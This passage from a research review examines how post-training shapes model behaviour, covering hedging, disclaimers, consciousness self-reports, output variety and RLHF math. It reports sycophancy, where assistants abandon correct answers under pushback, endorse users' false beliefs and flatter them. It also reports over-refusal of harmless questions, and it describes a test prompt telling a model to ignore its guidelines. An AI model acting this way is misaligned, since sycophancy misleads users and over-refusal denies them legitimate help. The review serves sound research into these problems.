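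Other rewards discourage hedging. Fein and colleagues found that reward models became much less accurate when a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. A reward model could well penalise doubt about a fact while favouring tactful vagueness in personal advice.

Counting qualifiers also can't show whether they are justified. The "may" in "This drug may interact with alcohol" is right if the evidence is uncertain, but not if the interaction is well known. To show that tuning makes models hedge too much, a study would need questions with known levels of uncertainty and answers to them from every stage of training.

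### Taking positions

When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave evasive answers that became well known, but RLHF didn't cause them. Later evidence suggests that tuning often makes models take a position more readily.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They began with SFT on the preferred answers, then used either PPO or DPO. At each stage they asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about demographic groups. Agreement rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, mostly during SFT.

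In another test, Li and colleagues described 983 morally wrong actions and asked models whether each one was against human morality. The share of wrong answers fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO, which they count as an improvement in ethics. But "yes" was always the correct answer, so the models may just have learned to say yes more often. Including some harmless actions would have distinguished better moral judgement from a tendency to agree.

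Li and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues (2022) and Anwar and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF tends to make models, especially larger ones, express stronger political views. These findings show that RLHF doesn't inherently make a model politically neutral, though they concern older models, and developers may since have trained for neutrality.

Yang and colleagues tested newer models with questions written by Perez and colleagues. In each prompt, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would agree with them about half the time. The base models agreed with the user in about 72% of answers, and the finished models in 92% to 94%.

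Yang and colleagues discarded answers without a clear stance, so these figures don't measure how often a model declines to take a side. They show that when tuned models do take a side, it is usually the user's, which complicates any measure of political neutrality. A model that agreed with left-wing and right-wing users alike could look even-handed on average while giving hardly anyone a balanced answer.

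The loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured on value-laden prompts doesn't show whether tuned models give sanitised answers either, because a model can give the same answer every time and still take a firm position. A better test would ask the base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of one model political questions without mentioning the user's views, then count the answers that take no side. Li and colleagues sorted their models' answers into yes, no and neutral, but counted only the yes answers in their score.

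### Leaving things out

Showing that an answer omits something requires knowing what it should have included. For summaries, researchers could mark the contested claims in each source text and count how many appear in the SFT and tuned versions. Krasitskii and colleagues measured only overall overlap with a reference summary, which may itself leave out the same claims.

There is better evidence that tuned models leave out corrections they could make. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, wrote 300 prompts that attributed 15 famous poems to the wrong poets. The assistants they tested could name the right poet when asked. But when a user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, for example, and asked for an analysis, the assistants often repeated the mistake without mentioning Donne.

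Sharma and colleagues didn't compare these assistants with their base models, so they can't say whether tuning caused the omission. The ELEPHANT results suggest that some of it comes from pretraining. One part of that test checks whether an answer accepts or challenges a questionable premise. For most of the models Yang and colleagues tested, acceptance was already very common in the base version and changed little after tuning. That makes sense, because web text usually continues from what came before without disputing it.

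### When neutrality is useful

Whether a neutral answer is a fault depends on the question. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a test that accounts for this by labelling each claim a user makes as, for example, valid, refuted, contested or based on values. "Contested" means that there is substantial evidence on both sides or substantial disagreement among experts. Agreeing with a valid claim counts as correct, and strongly challenging one counts as a mistake.

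On a contested claim, a balanced answer is more accurate than a confident one. There is also a practical argument for balance on questions of value. A popular chatbot that leaned the same way in every conversation could influence millions of people, whereas a partisan newspaper columnist is one voice among many. A user who wants the strongest case for one side can still ask for it.

The same balance becomes misleading when the evidence is one-sided. If someone asks whether it would be reasonable to secretly sedate a neighbour's dog, the answer "People have different views on this" sounds neutral but omits that the sedative could kill the dog. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list hedging and false balance among the ways a model can endorse a bad claim without openly agreeing with it.

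A bland answer can also flatter the user. ELEPHANT classes indirectness as a kind of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because an answer that avoids direct guidance also avoids embarrassing the user. For example, someone who has been blocking a neighbour's drive in revenge for a barking dog may be happy to hear that every situation is different, since that answer doesn't criticise what they did.

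### Assistants that agree too much

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested: Claude 1.3, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat. The assistants praised an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it and less when they claimed to dislike it. The assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2.

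To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used the features to predict which answer raters had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, although truthfulness also helped. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

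An effect of that size can still matter when β is low, as with the slight preference for certain words. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to select high-scoring answers or train a model to produce them, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this is because agreement is only one of several things the preference model rewards.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human judgements and asked whether agreement was appropriate in each case. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user, and its grades matched people's on about 92% of test items. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

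| Data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Refuted moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

They conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That describes HH-RLHF fairly well, but in Chatbot Arena the gap is larger for moral claims that the grader considered refuted than for valid factual claims. A developer who trained on those votes could easily teach a model to tell people that their bad behaviour was fine.

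The difference may depend on who judges the answers. Chatbot Arena voters are ordinary users who choose between answers to their own prompts. HH-RLHF used paid workers acting as users, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, whose analysis of RLHF comes next, conjecture that raters who write their own prompts will reward more sycophancy, because they believe the mistaken claims in their questions. The Chatbot Arena figures fit that conjecture, but the three collections differ in too many other ways for a comparison to confirm it.

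### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference tuning makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. For a single prompt, divide the reference model's answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. If β is the price of the KL penalty, the optimum changes the share of agreeing answers by:

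p(1 − p) · (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

- p is the share of agreeing answers under the reference model.
- m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, where r is the reward and more probable answers count for more.
- m_correct is the same average over the correcting answers.
- Z is the average over all the answers, which is always positive.

Agreement increases if m_agree is larger than m_correct and decreases if it is smaller. When the reference model nearly always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so a modest difference in reward has little effect on agreement.

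Suppose a user wrongly insists that dogs bark at night only when they are hungry. The SFT model agrees in 30% of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores 0.1 more than every correcting one. With β at 0.1, training raises the share of agreeing answers to 54%. If the correcting answers score 0.1 more instead, the share falls to 14%. The algorithm, the penalty and the starting model are the same in both cases.

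A few very high-scoring answers can make agreement more common even if agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose that every correcting answer scores 0.5. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.4, but the tenth is unusually charming and scores 1.0, for an average of 0.46. With β at 1, agreement falls from 30% to 29.6%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 87%, because a lower β means stronger optimisation, which shifts more probability to the highest-scoring answers. A developer who compared only the average scores would expect training with this reward model to reduce agreement.

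Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, so the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts.

Next, they sampled several answers to each prompt from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward score. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on the prompts where it earned a higher reward and fell on the others. This was partly to be expected, because they had used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to pick the answers. A model trained with PPO also endorsed users' mistakes more often than its SFT version did, which is more independent evidence.

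The analysis also suggests subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the dog example, subtracting 0.1 would keep agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty prevents agreement from increasing while changing the result of training as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model this way. The penalty would require a program that reliably detects such agreement, and a model in training might learn to flatter users in ways the program missed.

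### Sycophancy before preference tuning

Preference tuning can increase sycophancy, but most of the sycophancy in the open models that Yang and colleagues studied was present before this tuning. In addition to testing opinions and advice, they checked whether models would abandon correct answers to mathematical and medical questions when a user argued with them.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference tuning | Final |
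|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Validates, hedges or accepts framing | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
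| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 went through RLVR between preference tuning and the final version.

The direction of the change depends on the test. The finished models abandoned correct answers less often than the base models, but they agreed with opinions more often and were much more accommodating when giving advice. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The biggest increase after SFT came from RLVR, which raised Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points. This is surprising because RLVR uses programs to check answers, and those checks shouldn't reward agreement about politics. Nobody has shown why it happened.

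Research on a model's internals also suggests that tuning strengthens a tendency the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified attention heads, components that move information between words, that contribute to sycophantic agreement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ten strongest early heads also had an effect in the base model, but it was less than half as large.

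Yang and colleagues argue that sycophancy comes less from human preferences than from developers' choice of training data, though their evidence allows for both. They found a pattern of activity in each model that accompanies sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly the training data produced it. The four datasets with the strongest effect were all SFT datasets. But within the preference data, preferred answers produced the pattern more strongly than rejected ones in all three families, so the preferences also favoured sycophancy.

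They also acknowledge that much of the SFT data came from advanced models that had already been preference-tuned, so sycophancy, like a lack of variety, may spread from one chatbot to the next through imitation.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of excessive flattery came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the update had made the model too flattering to be reliable. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that this kind of failure comes from giving too much weight to short-term preference signals during post-training.

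If that account is right, the problem was the weight of one signal in the reward, not preference tuning in general. But the withdrawal can't confirm this, because returning to an earlier version undoes every change in an update, and the improvement could come from any of them. To find out whether the reward determines the tone, researchers need to train copies of one model identically except for the reward.

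Bhattacharjee and colleagues did a small version of this with Llama 3.2 3B. A language model scored the answers against written criteria. Some sets of criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony, while matching sets played the same values down. After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the first kind of set agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained on the second.

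The difference is modest, and the researchers had chosen 20 values because they seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. When they picked values at random, agreement sometimes went up and sometimes went down. Both results fit the idea that a model's tone depends on what the reward favours. The prompt can also affect agreement, without any change to the weights. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, more than twice the difference between the two kinds of criteria.

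## Where do refusals and "As an AI language model" come from?

"As an AI language model" recurs almost word for word, so it is much easier to trace than flattery or hedging, which have no fixed wording to search for. Researchers can count the phrase in a model's training data, then check how readily the model produces related wording after each stage of training. For the open model OLMo 2, both kinds of evidence point to post-training as the source.

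### How a phrase becomes fixed

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole phrase is a product:

P(phrase | x) = P(t₁ | x) · P(t₂ | x, t₁) · P(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) · …

Suppose that the example dialogues for SFT often answer questions about taste with "As an AI language model, I don't have personal preferences", and someone asks the tuned model whether it likes dogs. To use invented numbers, suppose the model starts its answer with "As" 60% of the time, and each of the next four words has a 99% probability given the words before it. The model then writes "As an AI language model" 58% of the time, and nearly all the uncertainty is in the first word.

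A reward for safe replies can make the phrase even more common. If a disclaimer scores 0.2 more than an answer that names a favourite breed, and β is 0.1, the share of disclaimers rises from 58% to 91% at the optimum. The judges only have to prefer answers that avoid claiming to have a favourite, because the stock phrase is the most common way to write such an answer.

### The first few words

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many plausible next words a model has as it writes. Their branching factor is:

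B = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the model's answers to a prompt, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and N is their length in tokens. If the model chooses among four equally likely words at every step, the branching factor is 4. If it chooses between two words with probabilities of 95% and 5% at every step, the branching factor is about 1.2.

Across 50 sampled answers per prompt, the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 had a branching factor (roughly, the number of plausible next words) two to five times lower overall than the base versions. At the start of an answer it was sometimes ten times lower, falling from 12 to 1.2 in one case. This probably explains why raising the temperature had so little effect on text-davinci-002. Temperature changes how the program picks the next word, which hardly matters when barely more than one is plausible.

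Only the chat models used templates, so the format may account for some of the drop. The calculation also keeps only the most likely words, just enough to cover 90% of the probability, so a word with a probability of 91% counts as the only option.

Yang, Li and Holtzman suggest that tuning mainly steers a model towards stylistic openings such as "Sure", and that the base model could already produce the predictable text that follows. To test this, they had the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 write answers, and let a small chat model supply a single word whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which describes the same experiment, reports that most of the borrowed words came early. This is partly because of the rule for borrowing words, since base models tend to be least certain at the start of an answer. Better evidence is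 that a few borrowed words made the rest of the answer more predictable.

Other researchers have looked for the words that tuning changes most. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) trains an addition to a base model's final layer to imitate the tuned model, while the rest of the base model stays frozen. The words this addition made more or less likely were mainly stylistic. But changing the final layer can't reproduce anything that tuning did deeper in the network, so the method is likely to find stylistic changes.

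Lin and colleagues developed a more direct comparison, which checks how highly the base model ranked each token in a tuned model's answer. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies it to models trained for code and mathematics. In these models, SFT caused far larger departures from the base model's rankings than GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLVR. This agrees with the small effect of RLVR on variety in OLMo 2, though results on reasoning problems may not carry over to conversation.

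*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) describes LIMA, a project that tuned a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Its results supported the idea that tuning is superficial, changing only style. The paper also cites evidence that performance keeps improving with more post-training data, and argues that reasoning ability may go deeper than style. The superficial account explains set phrases such as "As an AI language model" much better than it explains mathematical skill.

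### Refusals

Refusals can acquire their standard wording in the same way. Developers train the model on example dialogues in which the assistant declines a harmful request, and on comparisons in which declining is rated above complying. Useful answers about dogs, tax and chemistry share little wording, but refusals on all three subjects can begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," so the model is trained on that opening many times.

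The same training can lead a model to refuse harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal. Suppose one person asks how much sedative would quieten a neighbour's dog, and another asks what sedative a vet might prescribe for their own dog before a flight. A reward model that saw mostly malicious questions like the first could learn to score refusals higher whenever a question mentions a dog and a sedative, just as reward models learned to favour long answers.

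When β is low, even a small error in the reward that favors refusals could make the model refuse many harmless questions. Human judges who prefer evasive answers can add to the problem. A safety test made up only of harmful requests would miss it, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Measuring over-refusal requires harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, with results for both kinds reported together.

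Developers have been moving from flat refusals towards partial answers. If a user asks how to sedate a neighbour's noisy dog, a model could decline to give a dose, warn that a sedative might kill the animal, and explain how to complain about the noise. In training, this partial answer has to score higher than both a flat refusal and an answer that gives the dose, so labelling requests "refuse" or "comply" isn't enough. Partial answers also make over-refusal harder to count, because a program that searches for "I'm sorry" will miss an answer that leaves out something the user legitimately needed.

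### Counting the phrase in the training data

Šekrst traced the wording of AI disclaimers through two families of open models. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a text collection that predates the spread of chatbots, while OLMo 2 was trained on newer text that includes chatbot transcripts. Šekrst tested the 410-million-parameter Pythia at 34 points during pretraining and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at 32, and briefly tested a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia to check the effect of size. Šekrst then tested OLMo 2 after SFT, after DPO and in its finished form, which had also gone through RLVR. The models generated about 90,000 continuations from a fixed set of prompts.

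The next table gives the number of uses per billion tokens.

| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | SFT data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| as an AI, I | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have access | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Dolma is a proxy for OLMo 2's pretraining text and isn't exactly the same. Šekrst estimated the size of the SFT data from its character count, and other plausible estimates would change the figure of 2,664 to between about 2,400 and 2,900. Neither uncertainty matters much when the difference is more than 9,000-fold.

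"As an AI language model" occurs 742 times in Dolma and 1,737 times in the SFT data. These counts are closer than the rates because Dolma has about 4,000 times as many tokens. A phrase can therefore be very rare in pretraining data and common in post-training data even if few people wrote it.

Šekrst had expected OLMo 2 to pick up the habit from newer web text, and tested this by giving the models the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and comparing the probabilities of six possible next words. Among those six, the base version of OLMo 2 gave "access" 96% and "feelings" 0.13%. "Feelings" stayed at about 2% or less from the first billion tokens of pretraining to the four-trillionth. After SFT it rose to 25%, with "access" at 24% and "opinions" at 30%, and DPO barely changed the figure for "feelings".

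The base model could already write in the voice of an AI. Of the 765 passages in which it used "I" as an AI, 74% came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. It rarely wrote that way when a prompt asked a question. SFT trained the model so that it usually answered as the chatbot character.

The counts and the timing are strong evidence that OLMo 2 learned these phrases from the SFT data. Šekrst didn't run the most direct test, which would be to remove the phrases from the data and repeat the training. The preference data is harder to interpret because the counts cover both preferred and rejected answers, so, as with the lighthouse stories, they don't show whether the judgements favoured the wording.

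### What SFT and DPO each contributed

Šekrst asked each version of OLMo 2 ten questions, such as "Are you conscious?" and "Do you enjoy conversations like this?", and collected 25 answers to each. The questions appeared in several settings, including on their own and after the statement "You are a system with no inner life whatsoever." Šekrst repeated the tests on the tuned versions without their chat templates.

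| | Template | Base | SFT | DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks as an AI, all settings | yes | – | 31.1 | 33.5 | 33.8 |
| | no | 1.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Says yes to a plain question | yes | – | 25.2 | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| | no | 30.0 | 27.2 | 26.0 | 32.4 |
| Says no to a plain question | yes | – | 44.0 | 61.2 | 58.8 |
| | no | 41.2 | 44.0 | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| Says no after "no inner life" | yes | – | 96.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
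| | no | 53.6 | 52.8 | 50.0 | 48.8 |

All figures are percentages of answers. With the template, SFT greatly increased how often the model spoke as an AI but had little effect on how often it said yes to a plain question. DPO then halved the share of yes answers. That share fell again in the finished model, from 12.4% to 8.0%, but this drop is small enough to be due to chance.

Without the template, the effect of DPO disappears. The SFT version answers yes 27.2% of the time and the DPO version 26.0%. DPO evidently trained the model to avoid certain claims when the template marks the text as the assistant's turn. But plain text is an unfamiliar format for a chat model, so the comparison doesn't perfectly separate the effect of training from the effect of the format.

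A program sorted the answers by keywords, so these figures are rough. It counted "I don't" as a no and "certainly" as a yes, regardless of the rest of the sentence. The base model's answers often contained such words by accident, which makes its percentages hard to interpret. Two of the ten questions were controls, and one asked whether the model is made of parameters, so a yes to it isn't a claim to have feelings.

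### Changing the question

The finished OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers when Šekrst asked it plainly. When Šekrst asked for one word and no hedging, it denied being conscious in 15 answers and claimed to be conscious in 9. When Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19.

The demand for one word may matter because the model can't start with its usual "As an AI language model" and follow it with a denial. Its first word, "yes" or "no", determines the answer. With only 25 answers to each question, however, the change from 23 denials to 15 is much less certain than the change to 19 claims.

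After SFT alone, the model claimed to be conscious only 3 times in 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. So the later stages made it less likely to claim consciousness when asked plainly and much more likely to claim it when told to ignore its guidelines. They may have made the model better at following instructions in general, and this instruction suggests that the user doesn't want the usual answer.

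The model described itself differently under other prompts. Asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning. Some changes of wording had larger effects than removing the chat template, although Šekrst calls the template the strongest influence on how the model describes itself. The instruction to ignore guidelines raised claims of consciousness by 68 percentage points, while removing the template cut denials after "no inner life" by 43 points. Šekrst argues that because the answers are so unstable, neither the denials nor the claims are evidence about what goes on inside the model.

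### Denials in 115 models

Šekrst's models are tiny by current standards. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) surveyed 115 much larger models from more than 25 developers, with about 40 conversations each. DeTure asked each model which creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, had it respond to that prompt, then asked it to describe and rate the experience. The model denied having preferences in its first reply in 11.4% of the 4,595 conversations, and denied having experiences in its final reply in 18.0%.

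Denial rates varied widely between models. In 84 of the 115 models, denials made up no more than a quarter of replies at either the start or the end of the conversation. Models in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family issued denials 82% to 95% of the time at both points, and OLMo 2 had similar rates, which agrees with Šekrst's results. Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never issued them. Some models' rates changed during the conversation, with GPT-5.1's rising from 5% to 85% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0% to 50%.

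This pattern suggests that denial depends on each developer's choices, and that a chatbot doesn't have to deny having feelings. But DeTure measured only behaviour, so the survey can't show which training stage or data caused a difference.

When models denied having preferences in their first reply, they later denied having experiences 57% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. DeTure takes this as a sign that denial training is stable. Much of the gap may reflect differences between models, because a model that nearly always denies such things will do so both times. The first denial also stays in the conversation and can make another more likely.

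The survey has other weaknesses. Language models did the labelling, and people checked only a sample. The final questions cited research on introspection, which could encourage a model to claim experiences. DeTure also credits Claude as a co-author, although the survey includes Claude models.

The title refers to the bolder claim that models trained to avoid the word "consciousness" still write about it in disguise. DeTure used a language model to analyze 100 writing prompts from conversations that began with a denial, and it found recurring themes such as thresholds, archives and silence. DeTure doesn't report the same analysis for conversations that began without a denial. These themes may just be common in fiction written by language models, as lighthouses and their keepers are.

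### Accepting warmth, denying distress

Tuned models don't reject every description of an inner life. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 open models and got enough valid answers to score 183 of them. Half the items concern warmth, absorption and meaning, such as "even little things can make me happy". The other half concern distress, loss of control, personal flaws and risky ambitions. Scores range from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

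Across 67 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version, post-training raised the warmth score in 62, by an average of 0.20. The distress score rose by only 0.04 on average, but individual changes ranged from −0.39 to +0.41. Post-training therefore seems to teach nearly all models to accept pleasant descriptions of themselves, while its effect on unpleasant ones varies.

Size explains part of the variation. Larger post-trained models tended to have lower distress scores, with a correlation of −0.42, compared with +0.11 among base models. The clearest case is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which fell from 0.47 as a base model to 0.08 after post-training.

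These models can still produce the statements they reject about themselves. In an earlier round with 41 chat models, the quarter with the lowest distress scores averaged 0.19 on the distress items when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical person. The highest quarter averaged 0.54 and 0.58. The low-scoring models had evidently learned to avoid certain statements when speaking as themselves.

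Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that developers may place stricter limits on their most capable models. Larger models may also be better at learning exactly which statements the training data avoids. Either explanation would fit the scores. In the OLMo models whose training stages are published, the large changes in distress scores came during SFT, and DPO and RLVR only refined them. DPO played a larger role in Šekrst's results, but those results concern answers in the model's own words.

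Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison combines the effects of training and format, because they forced base models to answer with a number on the scale, while post-trained models had chat templates and could refuse. Most of the 23 models without scores refused often, and these may have been the most likely to reject statements about distress. The link with size holds among post-trained models alone, so it doesn't depend on the change of format. But the researchers noticed it only during the analysis, and it needs checking on new models.

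### How often the phrases appear in ordinary answers

All these tests ask models about themselves, which most users rarely do. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) give a rough figure for more ordinary questions in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*. They put 15,000 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit to four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Before comparing the models' answers with people's, they filtered out answers with wording such as "as an AI", "I'm a language model" or "I don't have". This removed 23% of the questions, leaving 11,515.

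The same number of questions remained for every model, which suggests that a question was removed if any of the four models' answers contained such wording. If so, the 23% of questions removed could correspond to as few as about 6% of individual answers, if no two models ever matched on the same question, or as many as 23%, if all four always did.

The search terms were also broad enough to match "I don't have a recipe, but try adding salt", so the figure overstates how often "As an AI language model" itself appears. AskReddit probably raises the rate as well, because many of its questions ask about personal experience. But Krishnappa and colleagues told the models to give only the answer in fewer than 50 words, which may have discouraged disclaimers. They say that most of the lost questions concerned personal experiences, emotions or physical sensations. An answer such as "I have never tasted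 anything" isn't an unnecessary refusal, so the 23% isn't a rate of over-refusal.

### From denial to stated uncertainty

According to Šekrst, Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, expresses uncertainty about whether Claude has any form of consciousness. Anthropic asks the model to express uncertainty too, instead of claiming or denying consciousness. OLMo 2 had no such instruction, and only 12 of the finished model's 1,250 answers to Šekrst's questions expressed uncertainty in their first 300 characters, which were all the study kept.

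Uncertainty was also less common than denial in DeTure's survey, at 1.4% of first replies and 6.2% of final ones. These figures may be too low. DeTure describes separate labels for the two, but also says that an answer calling the question genuinely uncertain gets the same label as a flat denial. If the survey mixed them this way, it can't reliably measure a shift from one to the other.

A model's stated uncertainty about whether it is conscious can be as much a product of training as the denial it replaces. Asking Claude Šekrst's reworded questions would show how firmly it has learned to express uncertainty. If Claude expressed uncertainty when asked plainly but claimed or denied consciousness when the prompt hinted at either, its uncertainty would depend on the wording as much as OLMo 2's denials do.

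## Can the lost variety be recovered?

Rewording a question can change a tuned model's answer, as OLMo 2's claims about consciousness showed, so the model can produce more than its usual answer. A different prompt or a little more training might bring back answers that tuning has only made unlikely, but a new prompt won't help if tuning has destroyed the information the model needs to write them. Most of the evidence suggests that the missing answers have only become unlikely, although nobody has shown that a tuned model can still write everything its base model could.

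### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of sameness, also proposed verbalised sampling, a remedy that needs no training. The user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, and a program draws one according to those probabilities. For example, they might write "Give me five jokes about coffee and the probability of each" instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee". The tuned model may still tend to give the same reply to this prompt, but that reply contains five jokes for the program to draw from.

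If the five jokes get probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, two people who each draw from this list will get the same joke 26% of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities). If a model tells the joke about the mugged coffee 95% of the time, two people who ask it directly will get the same joke at least 90% of the time. But if the model gives everyone the same list, all its users will still get only those five jokes.

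Survey questions allow a stricter test, because researchers know how people answered them. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared two ways of predicting the results of the Pew Research Center's American opinion surveys. In the first, they described a different person in each of 100 prompts and collected one answer per prompt. In the second, they asked the model once for the share of people who would choose each option, which is essentially verbalised sampling without the final draw. On 100 questions, the two methods' results didn't differ significantly.

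| Task | Model | One answer per prompt | Description of all the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five artificial distributions | GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 100 opinion questions, five-point scale | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 24 opinion questions, two to four options | Three open models | 0.25, 0.30, 0.36 | 0.18, 0.20, 0.20 |

The figures are errors, measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and true shares, ignoring their signs. A perfect match scores 0. If 70% of people say yes and a model always says yes, the error is 0.3.

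Prompting a tuned model for several different stories at once also makes its stories more varied, but still less varied than a base model's. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* with base and tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They measured variety by having another model label features of each story, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. The prompts didn't ask for probabilities, so the study is only an approximate test of verbalised sampling.

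### Describing without sampling

The artificial distributions in the table show how badly a tuned model can fail to vary its answers on request. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts, and when they ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52%. Tuned models from five other families also favoured particular numbers. Giving GPT-4o a step-by-step procedure for sampling hardly helped, because the procedure itself required a random number.

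Tuning made the models in the study worse samplers, though the base models weren't reliable either. Across three pairs of base and tuned models, the average error was about 0.20 before tuning and between 0.34 and 0.54 afterwards.

Jang and colleagues conclude that the tuned model still has the information about the distribution but can't use it when it gives one answer at a time. The error of 0.03 is weak evidence for this because the prompts stated the target, so the model could have copied the figures. The opinion questions are better evidence because the prompts didn't include the survey results. GPT-4o's training data may have included published Pew results, but even then the model retained information that its single answers didn't reflect. An accurate description of opinion doesn't establish that the model could also write a convincing answer from each point of view.

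### Why a higher temperature does little

Raising the temperature might seem the obvious remedy, since it makes unlikely tokens more likely. If s_i is the model's score for token i and T is the temperature, then:

P(i) ∝ exp(s_i / T)

Raising the temperature shrinks every gap between scores. In the artificial tests, GPT-4o's highest-scoring answer led the runner-up by between 3.75 and more than 16 points. At a temperature of 1, a 14-point lead gives the top answer odds of about 1.2 million to one over the runner-up. Turning that into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, where the odds are still about 1,100 to one.

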